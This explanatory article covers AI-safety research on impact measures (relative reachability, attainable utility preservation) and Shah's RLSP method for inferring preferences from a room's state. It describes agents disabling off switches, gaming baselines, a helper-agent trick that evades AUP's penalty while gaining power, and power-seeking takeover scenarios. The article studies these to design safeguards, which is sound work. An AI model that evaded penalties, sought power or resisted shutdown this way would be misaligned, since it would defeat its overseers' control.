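# Rohin Shah on impact measures and learning preferences from the state of the world

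## Side effects and the two measures Shah was judging

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that was not part of its stated task. One proposed remedy is an impact measure, a formula for how much the agent changes the world. The designer subtracts the result from the agent's reward as a penalty. This approach is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent what people value. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued between 2018 and 2020 that no such penalty is likely to be safe, useful and independent of human values all at once. In 2019, he and four co-authors showed that an agent can infer some of what people care about from the state in which it finds their environment.

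Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. He had started out in program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and joined the center in his fourth year, according to CHAI's profile page *Rohin Shah*. Many people in the field knew him for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of new work on getting AI systems to do what people want. He sent the first issue to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018, and a year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers (Shah, 2019, *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*). He is now head of AGI (artificial general intelligence) alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to a podcast interview with him. In a piece for the DeepMind Institute, the lab's outlet for essays, he and Anca Dragan, one of his 2019 co-authors, argue for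 keeping the written reasoning of AI models open to inspection.

### The robot and the vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to reach a purple door, with a vase standing in the way. Its owner, Alice, asked it to go to the door but forgot to tell it to leave the vase alone, so the robot walks straight through the vase.

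The robot is working correctly. A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible, and its reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state of the environment. In the simple kind of reward function that Shah and his co-authors use, that number is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of the state, such as how many vases are broken, whether the robot is standing on a carpet, and whether it has reached the door. Alice's specified reward, the one she wrote down, gives the door a positive weight and broken vases a weight of zero. The short route saves time and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, so the best policy under that reward breaks the vase. The outcome also depends on the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state. Stepping onto the vase's square breaks the vase, and no later action repairs it.

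Alice could put a negative weight on broken vases, but Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to all the others, so the agent will accept a major disruption in exchange for a tiny gain on the task. They also saw a reason to look for a general solution, since knocking over furniture is probably bad whether the robot is cleaning or painting, and a method that prevents it in one task might carry over to another.

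### Charging the agent for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general recipe as follows. At each time step $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The term $d$ measures how far the resulting state $s_{t+1}$ deviates from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily deviation is penalized.

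A penalty has an advantage over a prohibition. A robot forbidden to do anything irreversible could not break eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. For this to work, the designer has to get $\beta$ about right.

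If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, which is the obvious choice, every change counts against the agent, whoever caused it. Krakovna and her co-authors showed the result in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent has an unrelated errand to run. With this baseline, agents under either of the measures described below took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change.

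The inaction baseline, which is the state the environment would now be in had the agent never acted, removes that incentive. The customer eats the sushi in that state too, so the agent is not penalized for it. But this baseline causes a different problem when the belt carries a vase towards a fall and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. Had the agent never acted, the vase would have broken. Several versions of the penalty therefore led the agent to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to restore the baseline outcome. A stepwise variant avoids this by comparing each step with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action.

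All of these baselines rely on a clear notion of doing nothing. Gridworlds, the small worlds of squares in which researchers run these tests, have an explicit "do nothing" action, but the real world does not, as Victoria Krakovna conceded in an interview on the podcast AXRP. In the 2018 paper, she and her co-authors give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that outcome would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

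### Relative reachability

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and her colleagues proposed, charges the agent for closing off possibilities. Let $R(x; y)$ stand for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it cannot. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states $s$ in the set of states $S$:

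$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

Because of the maximum with zero, the penalty counts only losses in reachability. If the agent makes a state easier to reach, that neither raises nor lowers the penalty.

For example, suppose the room is three squares by three, with the vase on the middle square, the robot at the middle of the bottom row and the door at the middle of the top row. The robot can move up, down, left or right. There are eight possible states with the vase whole, since the robot can then stand only on the outer squares, and nine with the vase broken, which makes 17 in total. A robot that does nothing can still reach all 17, because it can walk around the vase or break it later. A robot that breaks the vase can no longer reach the eight states where the vase is whole, so its deviation is 8/17, or about 0.47. A robot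 that walks around the vase can still reach all 17 states, so its deviation is zero.

The direct route takes two steps and the detour takes four. If each step subtracts 0.1 from the robot's reward, breaking the vase gains it 0.2 before the penalty. The penalty applies to both steps of the direct route and totals 16/17 of $\beta$, so the detour is better when $\beta$ is above about 0.21.

This calculation penalizes breaking the vase because a vase can be broken but not mended, not because any term ranks a whole vase above a broken one. In a room where the robot could mend a broken vase but never break one, the same formula would penalize the repair.

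The robot might be able to glue a broken vase back together. A discounted version of the measure handles this case by making $R$ shrink with the number of steps needed to reach a state. A whole vase is then less reachable if it requires an hour of repair than if it is still standing, and the robot receives a penalty for the difference.

Because relative reachability averages over all states, its penalty also grows with the amount of damage. An older measure considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so its penalty reached the maximum after one broken vase and was no higher after a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can still be moved. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement,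 so the older measure penalized both equally and the agent chose the corner. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent $N$ auxiliary reward functions, which it does not pursue but uses as gauges. For the $i$-th of them, $V_i(s)$ is the attainable value: the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards if that function were its only goal. Krakovna and colleagues write the measure as an average:

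$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| V_i(s_t) - V_i(s'_t) \big|$$

The baseline $s'_t$ is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a sum instead of the average and calls the weight $\lambda$. It also divides the sum by the total value attainable after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel. Relative reachability is close to a special case, with one auxiliary goal for each state and only the losses counted.

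The example uses three auxiliary goals in the three-by-three room. Each goal gives a reward of 1 per time step while its condition holds, and each step of delay reduces the reward by a tenth. The table shows the attainable value of each goal after the robot's first move.

| Auxiliary goal | Robot does nothing | Robot steps aside | Robot breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase is whole | 10 | 10 | 0 |
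| Vase is broken | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Robot is at the door | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Average absolute change | 0 | 0.57 | 3.97 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is about seven times the penalty for stepping aside. Penalties total 4.3 on the direct route and about 2.4 on the detour, so with enough weight on the penalty the robot goes around. The detour still incurs a penalty because every ordinary step brings some goals nearer and puts others further off, and AUP penalizes both.

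One of those three goals was a whole vase, but AUP doesn't depend much on deliberately including such a goal. Turner and his co-authors generated auxiliary reward functions by assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1, and found that as few as five of these functions were enough to prevent side effects in one of their gridworlds. The small room suggests why. A random function has an 8/17 chance of assigning its highest number to one of the eight whole-vase states, and breaking the vase would make that state permanently unreachable. With five random functions, the chance that at least one is of this kind is about 96 per cent. Neither AUP nor relative reachability contains any information about what humans want, and in this sense both are value-agnostic, a property Shah also calls objectivity.

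Turner and colleagues had the off switch in mind when they penalized agents for becoming more capable of reaching goals. Suppose that people will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch. Disabling it raises the attainable value of nearly every goal compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In Krakovna's experiments with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. The choice of baseline also matters. The simplest version of AUP, which looks one step ahead, still disabled the switch because the shutdown had not yet happened at that moment, so the measured change was small.

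Krakovna and her colleagues noted that penalizing gains can hold the agent back from desirable changes more than penalizing losses would. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, can also be too high. In Turner's gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the chance to pursue any auxiliary goal, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached the goal. Researchers still build on AUP. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the measure's comparison with a baseline action but adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

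### Learning what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to recover the information that both measures leave out. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function, whereas IRL infers a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour. The record rarely has a unique explanation, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem "ill-posed". If Alice walks around the vase, she may care about vases, or she may just like the feel of the carpet beside it. People also make mistakes and act on limited information, so their actions are not always the best ones available. IRL commonly assumes that people choose better actions more often but not always, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a form of noisy optimality. In the version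 that Shah and his co-authors adopted, the probability of an action grows exponentially with the total reward the person can expect after taking it. If walking around the vase is worth one unit more to Alice than walking through it, she is about 2.7 times as likely to go around; if it is worth five units more, she is about 148 times as likely. One broken vase is then weak evidence that she does not care about vases, while a long record of detours is strong evidence that something along the direct route matters to her. Standard IRL needs such a record, or at least the sequence of states she passed through, but Shah and his co-authors set out to infer her preferences from the last state alone.

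## Why Shah doubts that impact measures can be a full solution

Shah doubted relative reachability and AUP because he thought it was hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. In issue 49 of the Alignment Newsletter, from March 2019, he wrote that impact measures clearly aimed at objectivity and safety but usually came with little discussion of usefulness. He expected a strong trade-off among the three that researchers would eventually have to deal with.

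In a forum post from around the same time, Shah defined the requirements more exactly. A designer must first specify which reward functions the measure is compatible with. For AUP, these are reward functions with values between 0 and 1. Safety then means that the agent causes no catastrophe, whichever compatible reward function it pursues. Usefulness requires only that at least one compatible reward function gets the agent to do what people want. Objectivity applies to the set of compatible reward functions as well as to the penalty, so the designer can't use knowledge of human values to exclude the dangerous ones.

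Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. A penalty of zero is objective and leaves the agent as useful as before. A designer who knew exactly what people value could get safety and usefulness by penalizing only the changes people would regret. Shah gave an example of safety and objectivity without usefulness in 2018, after Turner posted a list of properties that an impact measure should have. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of at most 1, and doing nothing earns 0. If every action except doing nothing carries a penalty of 1.01, the agent will do nothing. Shah pointed out that this penalty had every property on Turner's list except being a natural concept. He wanted the list to also require that the measure rule out all extinction scenarios by itself while still allowing most of what people already used AI for.

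Shah doubted that a value-agnostic measure could do even this. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at board games, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would have been a catastrophe. He did not see how a measure with no information about values could permit AlphaGo in our world and forbid it in that one. Turner replied that human goals are not like this. He argued that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go and leave them able to beat it later, for instance by switching it off, whereas a real catastrophe destroys people's ability to pursue many different goals.

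Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, had a more general version of the objection. For any set of policies that a formal rule labels as safe, some utility function (a way of scoring outcomes) rates their results as catastrophic. Shah found this very similar to his own problem with impact measures, except that Armstrong was considering every possible utility function, while Shah was considering the "natural" things an agent might want. Shah's claim is therefore a judgement about likely cases, and he told Turner that he had not proved it. When Turner warned him against declaring a problem impossible after so little work on it, Shah restated the claim as a demand that designers explain why the argument does not apply to their measure.

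### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Shah worried that, under both relative reachability and AUP, a small weight on the penalty would permit catastrophes and a large one would prevent useful work. He feared that intermediate weights would permit catastrophes and also prevent useful work.

Suppose an agent can choose between doing nothing, a useful plan and a catastrophic plan. It picks the option with the highest score, which is the reward minus the weight times the impact.

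| Plan | Reward | Impact | Score at weight 0.1 | Score at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Catastrophic plan | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Catastrophic plan, if its impact is 50 | 1 | 50 | −4 | −14 |

When the catastrophe has an impact of 5, the agent prefers it at every weight below 0.2 and doing nothing at every weight above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, all three plans tie, so no weight makes the agent prefer the useful plan.

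When the catastrophe has an impact of 50, the useful plan wins at any weight between about 0.0043 and 0.2, so the designer could be wrong by a factor of ten and still get the right behaviour. A suitable weight exists only if the catastrophe earns less reward per unit of impact than the useful plan does. The useful plan earns 0.2 per unit, while the catastrophe earns 0.2 in the bad case and 0.02 in the good one.

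One weight also has to work for many tasks. A weight of 0.15 works for the task with the catastrophe of impact 50. But suppose another task has a useful plan with a reward of 0.8 and an impact of 8, and a catastrophe with a reward of 1 and an impact of only 4. At 0.15, the useful plan scores −0.4 and the catastrophe scores 0.4. The agent rejects the useful plan and causes the catastrophe, which is what Shah feared from intermediate weights.

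If catastrophes always score far higher than useful acts, the designer doesn't need to know the right weight in advance and can start with a very large one, then lower it until the agent begins to do something. If the catastrophe scores 50, the agent goes from doing nothing to the useful plan as the weight drops below 0.2, and the designer can stop there. If the catastrophe scores 5, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe.

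### Turner's case that catastrophes stand out

Turner expected a large gap because of power. An agent with a badly specified goal usually has no reason to harm people for its own sake, but money, computing capacity and freedom from interference would help it with almost any goal. Turner's "catastrophic convergence conjecture" is that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give the agent a reason to seek power. Taking control of the planet would greatly change how well the agent could pursue nearly every goal, so AUP should penalize it heavily, while making one paperclip would change very little. Turner's 2018 version of AUP used an act of about that size as its unit of impact, and the designer would allow the agent a fixed number of units.

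Shah's survey of the field, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, describes the hope that power could serve as an "objective" notion of impact that applies whatever the agent's goal is. In issue 91 of the Alignment Newsletter, from March 2020, he called the conceptual case for AUP his favourite part of Turner's series of posts on impact. He agreed that avoiding power-seeking was a reasonable plan and might be an important part of alignment. But he expected the working version of AUP to do something quite different from the conceptual one.

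### Useful work can have a high impact too

In issue 10 of the Alignment Newsletter, from June 2018, Shah described a problem with relative reachability's inaction baseline. In his example, an agent cuts down some trees to build a house. Without their shade, a shallow pond dries up, and the wind grows stronger and brings down more leaves. None of this happens in the baseline, so the agent might keep incurring penalties for these changes long after it cut down the trees. As the agent does more, the world moves further from the baseline, and the designer learns less from comparing the two.

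AUP has a related difficulty with the off switch. Anything that changes the chance of shutdown changes the attainable value of all the agent's goals at once. If each goal is worth 10 to a running agent and 0 to one that is off, raising the chance of shutdown by one percentage point changes every attainable value by about 0.1. Shah imagined that people might be used to the paperclip but slightly more likely to switch the agent off if it did anything else. AUP might then prevent the agent from doing anything else.

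Turner saw an advantage in this sensitivity, because an agent that avoids actions likely to get it switched off is in effect avoiding actions that people disapprove of. Shah liked this too, but thought it counted against the claim that AUP is value-agnostic. If AUP worked mainly by tracking approval, he would call it a form of value learning. Turner answered that the designer still wouldn't have to supply any information about values. Shah also thought this way of using approval was too limited, because the agent couldn't deflect an asteroid even if it knew that people wanted it to.

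Shah's test case for useful work was designing a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected that AUP would either forbid this or, with a looser penalty, permit some other plan that ends in catastrophe. One reason was that people might learn enough from the robot's design to build a dangerous general AI.

In April 2019 Turner asked other researchers why they were pessimistic about impact measures. One reply quoted the passage from issue 49 on the three requirements, and Shah confirmed that it was still the best summary of his position. He also cited Daniel Filan's answer as an example of the intuition behind it. Filan observed that running a computer gives off heat, which moves the air and alters later weather. The weather then affects when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. An impact measure has to leave out most of these effects, and Filan suspected that specifying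 which ones would take about as much human input as teaching an AI values.

In the earlier example, suppose the measure adds 180 units of irrelevant physical change to every plan except doing nothing. The useful plan's impact rises from 4 to 184, and the catastrophe's rises from 50 to 230. Both then earn about 0.0043 per unit of impact, so the range of suitable weights disappears.

Krakovna had the same concern about her own field. She wrote in that discussion that random auxiliary goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that could not perceive air molecules would avoid the problem, but it might also fail to notice poisonous gas in a room. She thought this might make it impossible for a measure to be both useful and truly value-agnostic. But she thought being value-agnostic mattered little in itself, as long as the measure was easier to design than a full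 account of human values.

### Catastrophes can have a low impact

Turner's conceptual version of AUP addresses Filan's point. The agent considers only its own beliefs about what it can achieve, and a shift in next month's weather hardly affects those. Shah's main objection in 2020 was to this use of beliefs. In Turner's account, an event has an impact when it changes how well the agent expects to do. But an optimal agent in a fully predictable world is never surprised. If it plans to take over a bank by evening and knows the plan will work, it already counts the bank's money among its resources in the morning. Opening the vault does not change its expectations, so it receives no penalty.

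The working versions of AUP therefore measure something else. They can use auxiliary goals as a stand-in for power, but Shah thought a capable agent could game them. They can also measure power against a deliberately simpler set of beliefs, but then the penalty doesn't use what the AI system understands about the world.

Armstrong showed how an agent could avoid AUP's penalty by building a helper. The agent's real goal is, say, to collect as much money as possible, and AUP penalizes changes in how well it could pursue some unrelated auxiliary goal. The agent builds a second machine that collects money for it. If the agent ever turns to the auxiliary goal, the machine obstructs it just enough to keep its ability to pursue that goal the same as before. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the agent and its helper together are far more powerful. Shah agreed that AUP measures a proxy for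 power, which fails once an agent is actively trying to get around it. Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and penalizing any gain in the agent's ability to achieve its main goal. He was more optimistic than Shah about such repairs.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that catastrophes would involve any one system having an unusually large impact. He expected AI to make the world faster and more complicated until people could no longer steer it, while each system did roughly what its owners wanted. Turner replied that limiting each agent might at least slow this down, but he later listed this scenario among his own reasons for pessimism.

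Shah's conclusion changed little over these two years, but his main reason for it changed more. In June 2018 he worried about the baseline and about mistakes in writing common sense down as a penalty, though he thought a penalty might work alongside methods that learn from people. From that autumn until April 2019 he mostly asked whether the agent could do anything useful. By March 2020 he was more worried that a capable agent would evade the penalty. A month later, on the AI Alignment Podcast's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020), he said he didn't know what the researchers' plan would be, but he could imagine one in which designers tell an AI system to pursue one goal without changing its ability to pursue others.

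### Other reasons to study impact

Turner took Shah to be pessimistic about using impact measures in AGI, and broadly agreed. In a comment on the podcast, he called the plan Shah had described pretty reasonable as such plans go, but he wasn't optimistic about using impact measures with superhuman agents and had no good explanation of how they would scale to AGI. He also didn't know how to get every developer to use them, and elsewhere he noted that one developer who loosened the penalty too far could undo everyone else's caution. He valued the research for "deconfusion", which means helping people think clearly about a subject. Work on AUP had led him to a mathematical account of why so many goals favour gaining power, and to the catastrophic convergence conjecture. None of this contradicts Shah, whose three requirements concern whether a penalty can work.

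Turner has since added a warning to one of these posts, saying he now considers it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. Training uses reward to adjust a system's behaviour, and the system need not end up pursuing reward. If he is right, the perfect reward maximizer in his conjecture and in Shah's objection may be a poor model of the systems people train.

Matthew Barnett, who also wrote about impact measures on the forum, thought some critics expected a penalty to do things it was never meant to do. He thought designers could use one to restrain an AI system while it is still learning what people value, and phase it out as the system learns more. They could also apply a penalty only during testing, or use it to limit an AI built for a single task. The fourth use he suggested was deconfusion. Shah's argument is strongest against the single-task AI, which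 has to do valuable work while the penalty is in place. A system in testing doesn't need to be very useful yet, though the penalty must still catch dangerous plans. If the system is learning human values, its designers have already given up objectivity.

### Tests of side-effect penalties

The largest early test of AUP used SafeLife, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move or die. The agent can move and create or destroy life in a neighbouring cell. It earns reward for building some patterns and removing others before it reaches the exit. The levels also contain neutral patterns, which it should leave alone even when destroying them would be quicker. According to issue 91 of the Alignment Newsletter, ordinary reinforcement learning agents did not avoid side effects at all. A simple penalty for departing from the starting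 state worked when the neutral patterns stayed still, but worked much less well when they oscillated.

To apply AUP, Turner and his colleagues trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a short list of numbers. A single auxiliary reward, a weighted sum of those numbers, was then enough to prevent side effects in at least some levels. This is evidence against the idea that a value-agnostic penalty must paralyse an agent in any complicated environment. It has less bearing on catastrophes, since a SafeLife agent can't hide its power in a helper or take over anything outside the game.

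More recent designs include some information about what people want. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline, but the agent first imagines situations and estimates how good or bad the results of its action would be in them. It receives a penalty only for effects it judges to be negative, not for harmless or helpful ones. This also removes AUP's general penalty for gaining power.

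*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the 2026 method that adjusts the weight while the system runs, addresses the dilemma directly. Its penalty adds up how far a set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, change their scores when the agent departs from a cautious default action. After each step the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a full violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless steps to cancel one violation.

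William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, who developed the method, proved that above some weight the agent always takes the default action. This is the inaction Shah described, but in their method the weight can later decrease. They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that record unethical choices, and it substantially reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, weaker overseers successfully constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. Violation rates closely matched the designers' targets in both tests. However, the method is not value-agnostic, because somebody has to define a violation. It also learns from violations after they happen, so it would not help if the first one were a catastrophe.

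*RLVP* (2026) uses a more direct penalty, on specific steps that the designers have ruled out. In small tasks with rules such as reading something before changing it, agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to finish the job but broke the rules. Adding the penalty brought violations close to zero, and task success stayed high. The researchers also tested the penalty on a benchmark where a language model runs real commands in an isolated computer environment that flags destructive actions, such as deleting a database. The penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the small model they trained rarely completed the tasks with or without it, so this benchmark can't show whether the penalty made the agent less useful. The penalty also covers only the kinds of damage that the environment can flag. The agent is not penalized for any other damage, just as Alice's robot was not penalized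 for breaking the vase.

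## How RLSP reads preferences from a single state

Alice never told her robot about the vase, but the fact that it is still standing is evidence about what she wants. She has been walking around the room for some time, and if she didn't mind broken vases, she would probably have knocked this one over by now.

Shah and colleagues built their 2019 paper on the observation that by the time a robot arrives in a home or an office, people have already arranged the place to suit themselves, so its condition contains information about their preferences. The inaction baseline is attractive for the same reason. Most changes to a room that someone has arranged to her liking make it worse, so a robot that does nothing usually does little harm. But penalizing every departure from that baseline also penalizes changes that people want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov,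 2019) gives the example of a robot whose owner wants coffee. Under an impact penalty, the robot might buy a cup instead of making one, because making coffee affects the water and the coffee machine.

The inference works best for conditions that take effort to maintain. If Alice's floor is clean, she can't have wanted it dirty or been indifferent, because either way she would eventually have walked across it in dirty shoes. We can learn much less from a dusty vase, since vases gather dust whatever their owner wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes an untrodden carpet that offers an alternative to a paved path. A robot that never saw anyone walk there can still infer that people kept off the carpet on purpose.

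### Comparing explanations for an intact vase

In principle, the robot could simulate what Alice would have done under each possible reward function and keep the ones that fit the room it observes. Shah and Krasheninnikov called this procedure "completely intractable", but it shows the logic of their algorithm.

A small example needs only two reward functions. Suppose that each time Alice crosses the room she walks either around the vase or through it, and that the two routes suit her equally well apart from the damage. Let $c$ be the cost she assigns to breaking the vase. Under the noisy rationality that IRL commonly assumes, she goes around with probability

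$$P(\text{around}) = \frac{e^{c}}{e^{c} + 1}$$

An indifferent Alice, with $c = 0$, avoids the vase on half her crossings, and an Alice with $c = 2$ avoids it on 88 per cent. The robot initially considers both equally likely and treats each crossing as a separate choice.

| Crossings so far | Chance the vase is intact if Alice is indifferent | Chance the vase is intact if she cares | Probability that she cares, given an intact vase |
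|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 64% |
| 5 | 3% | 53% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 28% | 99.7% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. After one crossing, for example, it is 0.88 divided by the sum of 0.88 and 0.50. After five crossings, even an Alice who cares would have broken the vase nearly half the time. An intact vase is still strong evidence that she cares, because an indifferent Alice would have left it intact about once in 32 times. An Alice who enjoyed breaking vases, with $c = -2$, would have left it intact about once in 40,000 times.

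If Alice's route never passes the vase, the vase stays intact whether or not she cares about it. Both explanations then predict the observed room equally well, so the robot's odds between them stay even however long she has lived there.

### From two candidates to a full set of weights

Shah and his co-authors named their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). Instead of comparing a few candidates, it searches over all possible weights on the features. With the weights written as $\theta$ and the features of a state $s$ as $f(s)$, Alice's reward is $r(s; \theta) = \theta^{\top} f(s)$. She starts in state $s_{-T}$, acts for $T$ steps, and leaves the environment in the observed state $s_0$. The choice rule from the vase example, extended to any number of actions, gives the probability that she takes action $a$ at step $t$:

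$$\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp Q_t(s, a; \theta)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q_t(s, a'; \theta)}$$

Here $Q_t(s, a; \theta)$ is roughly her expected total reward from that action until the robot arrives.

The robot doesn't know what Alice did, so it considers every past that could have led to the observed state. The probability of one past is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action and of each resulting change. Adding these up gives the probability of the observed state:

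$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The symbol $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the dynamics, which the robot has to know in advance. Without them, it couldn't work out that a broken vase stays broken, or distinguish the changes Alice caused from those that happen by themselves.

This sum can have an enormous number of terms. In the three-by-three room, a person who can move in four directions or stay put has about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 actions. RLSP avoids listing them by moving forward one step at a time and recording only how likely each of the room's 17 states is at each step, so one pass through the 20 steps involves 1,700 combinations of state, action and time. The method still needs a list of all the states, which is feasible in a gridworld. For larger environments,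 *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned models to simulate the past.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, used sampling to estimate a similar sum. They wanted to infer from one snapshot which of several goals a person was heading for. Earlier researchers had simulated whole journeys, but most of these missed the observed position, so they needed over 300,000 journeys per goal in a seven-by-seven grid. Chandra and colleagues traced paths backwards from the snapshot, as graphics software traces light backwards from a camera, and got comparable results from ten samples per goal. The method's inferences also matched people's judgements in three behavioural studies. However, the method only infers a person's goal, and doesn't infer what they would mind breaking on the way.

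### Improving the guess

RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable. It starts with a guess at $\theta$, calculates which small change would raise the probability fastest, makes that change and repeats. The direction of each change is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past} \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

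The last factor is the adjustment that ordinary IRL would make if the robot had watched Alice live through that past. RLSP averages these adjustments, giving more weight to pasts that are more likely under the current guess.

When actions have deterministic results, the IRL adjustment is the total of each feature along the past minus the total expected from someone with the guessed reward who started in the same place. In the vase example, suppose Alice has crossed the room once and the current guess gives broken vases a weight of zero. Someone with that reward would break 0.5 vases on average, but no vase was broken in any past consistent with the vase being intact now. The difference is −0.5, so RLSP lowers the weight. At a weight of −2, the expected number is 0.12, so the adjustment is smaller. When actions have uncertain results, another term corrects for luck, since Alice had to choose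 before she knew what would happen.

The adjustment in this example shrinks but never reaches zero, so the weight would keep falling. Shah and his co-authors used a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution that makes extreme weights less likely before the robot has observed anything. If the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the weight on broken vases settles at about −0.40 after one crossing and −1.18 after five.

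RLSP produces one best estimate of the weights. The researchers also tried drawing samples from the full range of plausible weights, but in early experiments this was slower and noisier, so they didn't pursue it. They thought the full range could still be useful, because a robot could use it to identify which weights were uncertain and ask Alice about them.

Jeon and colleagues proposed a simpler variant that treats the observed state as if Alice had chosen it from all possible states. It averages the reward over the pasts leading to each state and applies the noisy-choice formula to those averages. The result is close to RLSP's but not identical. The variant's advantage is that the same formula fits many other kinds of evidence, including demonstrations, physical corrections and a person switching the robot off. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the robot can combine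 them by multiplying their probabilities.

### Combining the inferred reward with the task

A robot that followed only the inferred reward would often do nothing. RLSP explains the observed state as the result of Alice pursuing her reward, so that state is very likely to receive the highest score. To get the robot to do its job, Shah and colleagues added the specified reward back in:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

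In this formula $\lambda$ weights the specified reward, not a penalty. Suppose the short route through the vase saves the robot 0.2 of specified reward, as in the earlier room, and a broken vase counts against it once. With the reward of −1.18 for a broken vase inferred from five crossings, the robot goes around the vase as long as $\lambda$ is below 5.9. With the reward of −0.40 inferred from one crossing, $\lambda$ has to be below about 2. The designer therefore still has to choose a weight, just as with an impact measure.

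The two rewards will often conflict, because people usually give a robot a task when they want something to change. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy it, even though she may have asked it to. Shah and his co-authors also tried centring the prior on the specified reward, so that RLSP would produce a combined reward directly. This seems more principled, but it assumes that Alice's own reward probably resembles the one she wrote for the robot. They pointed out that the two differ predictably, since she has already arranged the room for herself and wants the robot to alter it. In the vase, train and battery tests described below, the two methods performed about equally well, though adding the two rewards was slightly more robust.

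They suggested separating what Alice was trying to do, such as reaching the black door, from what she wanted to leave unchanged, such as the vase. The robot could then ignore her old errand and keep only her wish to protect the vase. One way to separate them would be to observe the effects of several people's actions, since people have different errands but mostly agree about vases. Alternatively, the robot could tell Alice about a conflict and ask what she wanted. They left both ideas for future work.

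### Tests in gridworlds

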